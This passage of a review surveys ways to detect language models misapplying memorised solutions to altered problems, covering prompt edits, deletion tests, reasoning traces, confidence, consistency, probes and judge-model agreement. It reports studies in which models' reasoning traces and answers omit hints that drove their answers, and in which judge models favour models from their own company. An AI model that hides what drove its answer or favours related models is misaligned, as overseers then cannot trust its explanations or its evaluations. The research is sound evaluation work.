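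An investigator often doesn't know which detail of a prompt to edit. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called CHIVE that automates the search. It collects 30 answers to the same request, and a language model looks through them for unexpected behaviour. That model then tries 5 to 15 edits to the prompt to find the cause.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, was asked to explain a script containing a function named randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and misstated it in 26 of 30 answers. When CHIVE renamed the two inputs a and b, only one answer in 30 was wrong. Gemma had apparently described the familiar kind of function that picks a number between a minimum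 and a maximum.

A full CHIVE investigation costs about $1 to $2, which is cheap for research but expensive to run on every chatbot message. CHIVE also investigates only what its language model first flags as odd, so it misses misapplied solutions that the model accepts as sound.

An investigator who tests a model by editing a question should put the edited version in a new conversation. In the same conversation, the model may repeat its first answer only because it has already given it. *DERELAB* (2026) included conversations in which new information changed the right answer. On one type of problem, GPT-5.1 kept its first answer in 43% of those conversations, and Qwen3-32B did so in 48%.

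### Deleting information the answer needs

Another check is to remove a necessary fact and see whether the model still gives an answer. *Load-Bearing Context* (Majmudar and Filatova, 2026) did this with 53 puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad. Each puzzle gives sentences in an unfamiliar language with their English translations, and the solver works out the language's rules to translate new sentences.

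To choose which example to delete, the researchers calculated a Question Damage Score:

score of an example = number of questions that need a word found only in that example

In a puzzle about Pali, an ancient Indian language, only the third example contains "hoti", meaning "is". Two questions need this word, so the example has a score of 2. In 46 of the 53 puzzles, at least one example has a score above zero.

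The researchers made two altered versions of each puzzle, one without its highest-scoring example and one without a random example. They told three models to write "N/A" wherever the examples didn't provide enough information. Excluding puzzles where a model had also abstained on the original version, GPT-5.4 abstained on none of the 106 altered puzzles, Gemini 3 Flash on two and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 21. Claude abstained after 11 targeted deletions and 10 random ones, so its abstentions didn't correlate with how much damage the deletion did.

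Gemini also judged whether each altered puzzle was still solvable. On 21 of the 53 puzzles, it scored at least as well on a version it had judged unsolvable as on the original. On seven of those, it scored higher, including a Cherokee puzzle where its score rose from 70% to 90%.

Some of these answers may come from memory, since the puzzles are public, but the scores don't prove it. Each score covers all the questions in a puzzle, and a deletion usually affects only a few of them. If Gemini had already failed those few, its score would stay the same. Each model also tried each version only once, so small improvements could be due to chance. The damage score treats every word as separate, although a solver can sometimes work out a missing word from related forms elsewhere in the puzzle.

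Deleting a necessary detail from a problem can help detect misapplied solutions, because the model may fill the gap with a detail from the problem it learned. If a river-crossing puzzle leaves out the boat's capacity, a careful solver would ask for it or state an assumption. A model that answers seven crossings without comment has used the capacity from the original puzzle.

All these checks require a person or program to identify a fact that matters. Scoring the original and edited questions together, as Li and colleagues do with selectivity, also guards against a model that favours one answer regardless of the facts.

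### Reading the trace

A reasoning trace can reveal the error directly if the model omits or rewrites the deciding condition, as when a model decided that "permanently infertile" rabbits were only temporarily infertile. But checking only for omissions would miss most misapplied reasoning. In Jang and colleagues' puzzle tests, Qwen3-32B failed to register the condition in at most about 6% of the errors it made with reasoning on.

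A reader could instead look for a return to the old solution, which the contamination ratio measures, but would need to know that solution. Misapplied reasoning is easier to detect when a model writes a warning about a trap but complies anyway, because the warning contradicts the answer.

Anyone who relies on a trace also assumes that it shows what drove the answer. Researchers usually test this by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that a professor favours one option. When the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the trace mentions it. In a 2025 test of this kind, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%.

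*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open reasoning models and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. The measurement is uncertain because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) similarly found an acknowledgement in the reasoning but not in the answer in 55.4% of cases, so a user who sees only the answer will often miss it.

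Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a trace that doesn't mention the hint may be incomplete rather than misleading, because a short text can't record everything that influenced an answer. When they replaced such traces with three dots, the answer often changed, so the traces had affected the answer even though they left out the hint. Sampling more traces made some hints more likely to be mentioned. When the hint came from a professor, a small Gemma model mentioned it at least once in 16 attempts almost 90% of the time. Extra attempts made little difference for hints hidden in formatting or metadata.

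Their argument is relevant to what a trace can explain but less useful for detection, because someone reading a single trace will miss an unmentioned influence whether the text is incomplete or misleading. The hint tests may also be an easier case than misapplied reasoning, since a hint is a specific sentence that a model can mention, whereas the influence of a famous puzzle comes from its whole wording and from training.

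Even a fully faithful trace wouldn't solve the detection problem, because a model can accurately write out a method that doesn't fit the task. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent link between how faithful a trace was and whether the answer was correct. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), models also sometimes make a mistake in the trace and reach the right answer without writing a correction, so a checker that looks for faulty steps would raise a false alarm in those cases.

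### When the last line distorts the experiment

Researchers often test which parts of a reasoning trace matter by corrupting some steps, giving the trace back to the model and checking whether its answer changes. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, showed that the trace's format can distort this test. Many worked solutions end with a line such as "The answer is 24". Corrupting the last third of such solutions lowered the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B by 76 percentage points. When Garcia removed the answer line but kept the reasoning, the same corruption lowered accuracy by only 4 points.

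In another experiment, Garcia combined right and wrong reasoning with right and wrong final answers. The model answered correctly 95% of the time when the reasoning was wrong but the final answer was right, and 40% of the time when the reasoning was right but the final answer was wrong, so it was mostly copying the final answer. The effect was weaker in larger models. A 32-billion-parameter model from the same family answered correctly 94% of the time despite being given a wrong final answer.

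An investigator could make the same mistake with an altered puzzle. If the trace restates the boat's capacity early on and ends with "seven crossings", correcting the capacity might leave the answer unchanged either because the model ignored the capacity or because it copied the last line. Removing that line first would help distinguish these explanations. Garcia also recommends checking how often the model answers correctly with no trace at all, because a model that can answer without the trace will seem unaffected by any change to it.

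### Confidence and agreement

A checker can use a model's stated confidence without an answer key, and it has some value on average. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), a model was usually more accurate than its stated confidence implied. The exception was a set of cases with conflicting signs of Alzheimer's disease and depression, where it was right 44% of the time but had an average confidence of 73%. That set had only nine trials, but a misapplied diagnosis is likely in cases like these, where the evidence is closely split between two similar conditions.

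Familiarity can also raise confidence. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) found that the stated confidence of GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama tracked a subject's fame more closely than whether the model knew the particular fact. If the same holds for puzzles, a model would be most confident about the famous ones, whose stock answers it is most likely to misapply. Asking a model to assess its answer afterwards may not help much either. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026), models were about as confident in their own wrong answers as in the correct ones.

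Another common method is to ask the same question several times and trust the answer if it stays the same. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested this and other detectors on factual questions, separating errors that a model repeated in all 15 extra samples from errors that varied. The scores below, for Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, are AUROC values, which give the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

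| Detector | Repeated errors | Varying errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's words | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Asking the model if its answer is true | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Agreement between samples | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Probe of internal activity | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Probes of this model and a second one | 0.87 | 0.94 |

Agreement was the best of the first three methods at detecting varying errors and the worst at detecting repeated ones. Larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many repeated ones, so agreement may become less useful as models improve. Misapplied solutions probably tend to be repeated errors, as Claude Opus 4.6's consistent errors on everyday questions suggest.

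A model can often be wrong even when its repeated answers to a question mostly agree. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed tests in which GPT-4.1 answered difficult science questions 50 times each. On questions where at least 80% of its answers agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time.

Reasoning can make a model's wrong answers agree with each other more often. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared the same Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off. For the 32-billion-weight model on one mathematics test, the chance that two wrong answers to a problem matched rose from 30% to 49% with reasoning on. It rose in all ten comparisons across models and tests. Reasoning also left far fewer problems on which the model was mostly wrong, so this isn't a reason to turn it off. But an error that remains after reasoning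 is harder to catch by asking again. Giving more weight to confident answers didn't help, as none of 280 combinations of method, model and test reliably beat a simple majority vote.

A second model may detect errors that the first one missed. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error. But when two models share an error, the second tends to accept it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judge models overrated weaker models in this way, especially those from the same company as the judge.

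### Probes of internal activity

A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict something, such as whether an answer is wrong, from a model's activations. Because it doesn't depend on what the model says, it can sometimes detect errors that the model states confidently. In tests on small compressed models, *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) compared probes with detectors that rely on repeated sampling. In all 12 combinations of model and dataset, the best probe's AUROC was at least 0.367 higher.

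Tan and colleagues' results are less encouraging for misapplied solutions, because their probe also did worse on repeated errors (0.79 against 0.92). Its score on repeated errors fell to 0.73 when they trained it on one set of questions and tested it on another. Adding a probe that read a second model's activations while that model processed the answer raised the score to 0.83.

A probe can also learn to detect a task's format instead of the reasoning used to solve it. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to tell three types of reasoning apart, and it was right 100% of the time. But each type came from a different dataset with its own style and format. When the researchers removed the information about dataset and format from the activations, accuracy fell to about 33%, which is chance.

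Since each dataset contained only one type of reasoning, removing all trace of the dataset would also have removed any real signal about reasoning. The result therefore shows that the perfect score was no evidence of such a signal, but not that no signal exists. A probe for misapplied solutions could fail in the same way, by learning to recognise riddles, if its wrong answers all came from altered riddles and its right answers from ordinary questions. A better training set would contain right and wrong answers to the same altered riddles.

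More elaborate tools don't yet solve this. Karvonen and colleagues asked a language model to predict whether a proposed edit to a conversation would change the behaviour. Three tools for interpreting activations did not improve its predictions. The tools' outputs usually included both the detail in the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever the causal link between them. One tool's output included that link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

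### What a warning is worth

A detector can catch most misapplied solutions and still be wrong about most of the answers it flags. Suppose, with invented figures, that 2% of a model's answers misapply a learned solution, and that a detector catches 80% of these but also flags 10% of the other answers. Out of 10,000 answers, it would correctly flag 160 of the 200 that misapply a solution and wrongly flag 980 of the other 9,800. Only 160 of the 1,140 flagged answers, or 14%, would be flagged correctly.

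A second check with the same rates, applied to the flagged answers, helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first one's:

| | Misapplied answers flagged | Other answers flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 160 | 980 | 14% |
| Two independent checks | 128 | 98 | 57% |
| Two checks with correlated errors | 146 | 592 | 20% |

The second check has a cost, since the pair now catches 64% of the misapplied answers instead of 80%. The last row assumes a correlation of 0.56 between the two checks' errors. If each check errs with probability e and the correlation is ρ, the chance that both err on the same answer is

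e² + ρ × e × (1 − e).

For false alarms, e is 0.1, so the chance is 0.01 + 0.56 × 0.09, or about 6%. Independence would give 1%, so most of the benefit of the second check disappears.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors were correlated, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the researchers' measure, the three provided about as much information as 1.4 independent judges. The study did not test whether the models could detect misapplied solutions.

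Similar models may share errors because they learn from overlapping text and go through similar later training. A stock answer that is common on the internet will appear often in every company's training data. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges from seven model families were worth only about two independent ones. Even a different kind of system may not make errors independently of language models, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and models built specifically to make decisions.

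Combining different kinds of models can help. In Hossain and colleagues' test, the errors of a leading model and a small open one had an average correlation of only 0.07. But the small models were much less accurate, and the three leading models together got more answers right (93.3%) than a mixed panel of 11 (91.5%). Human reviewers' errors aren't fully independent of models' errors. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), changing one word in an everyday problem caused similar errors in people and models.

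### Checks before release and checks in use

Before release, testers can write the questions themselves, so they know the deciding condition and the right answer. Edited and paired questions suit this stage best because they measure the error directly. Deletion can show whether a model fills gaps from a familiar problem, and trace experiments and probes can help explain the failures testers find. Testers can also measure how often a detector catches errors and raises false alarms, but they can't assume its warnings will be as reliable in use. If half the answers in a test were misapplied, 89% of the warnings from the check in the example above would be correct, compared with 14% in use.

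In live use, nobody has the right answer, and the user may not know which condition matters. A checker can still rewrite the request in an unfamiliar setting and compare the answers. This should reveal more than repeating the same wording, which would cue the same solution each time. The check fails if the model doing the rewriting drops the deciding condition, or if the new wording still carries the familiar meaning. Probes take little compute and can run on every answer, but only a company with access to the model's activations can use them. A trace reader can compare the model's restatement of the problem with the user's request, though this won't reveal a condition that the user never stated. If an agent's memory records when each solution applies, the checker can compare those conditions with the new task.

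A system could also prompt a model to name the facts that would change its answer, then check the request for them. This version of the edit check doesn't need an expert, but it depends on the model naming the right fact. Prompts to list the necessary conditions did little to improve selectivity in Li and colleagues' tests, so the idea needs testing on requests where the condition doesn't apply.

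The response to a warning should reflect how often warnings are wrong. In the example, blocking every flagged answer would stop 160 answers that misapply a solution and 980 that don't. A false alarm does much less harm if the system only asks the user a short question, such as whether the car is already at the car wash. Before an agent deletes files or a patient receives a drug, a check by a person may be worth the delay.
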